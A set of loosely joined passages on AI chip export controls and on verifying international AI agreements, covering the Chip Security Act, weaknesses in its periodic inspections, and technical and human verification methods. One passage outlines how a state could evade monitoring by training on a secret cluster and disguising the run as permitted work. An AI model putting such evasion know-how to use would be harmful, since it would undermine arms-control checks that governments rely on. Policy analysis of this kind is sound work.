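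The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to stop smugglers taking them to China, so it would not help Beijing. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The American chip industry's trade association has called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

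Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not show whether chips meant for Texas had gone to Ohio. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which could give owners time to move anything they wanted to hide. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

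Of the four methods, only inspections could confirm much about all three kinds of forgone project, but they depend on how much access the host allows. At a cancelled site, inspectors could look inside the halls. Barnett suggests that if the chips were still there, inspectors from a rival state could verify that the owner had disconnected the power. To check a cap, they would need records of what the chips had done, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

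*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such claims. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start with the methods that rely on people, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical methods need much more research before a government could rely on them.

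A cancelled site is therefore the easiest of the three to confirm today, but the country may give up little computing power by cancelling it. A training cap would be stronger evidence of restraint, though a rival can't yet verify one with much confidence.

A dismantled programme is the hardest to confirm because the work may have moved elsewhere, and Soviet visitors to Nixon's closed laboratories couldn't tell whether it had. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then disguise the large training run as permitted work on a monitored one. Inspectors could look for this by reviewing training methods and data at the monitored sites. Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance frontier research, so their colleagues might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. That check will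 become weaker as AI systems do more of the research.
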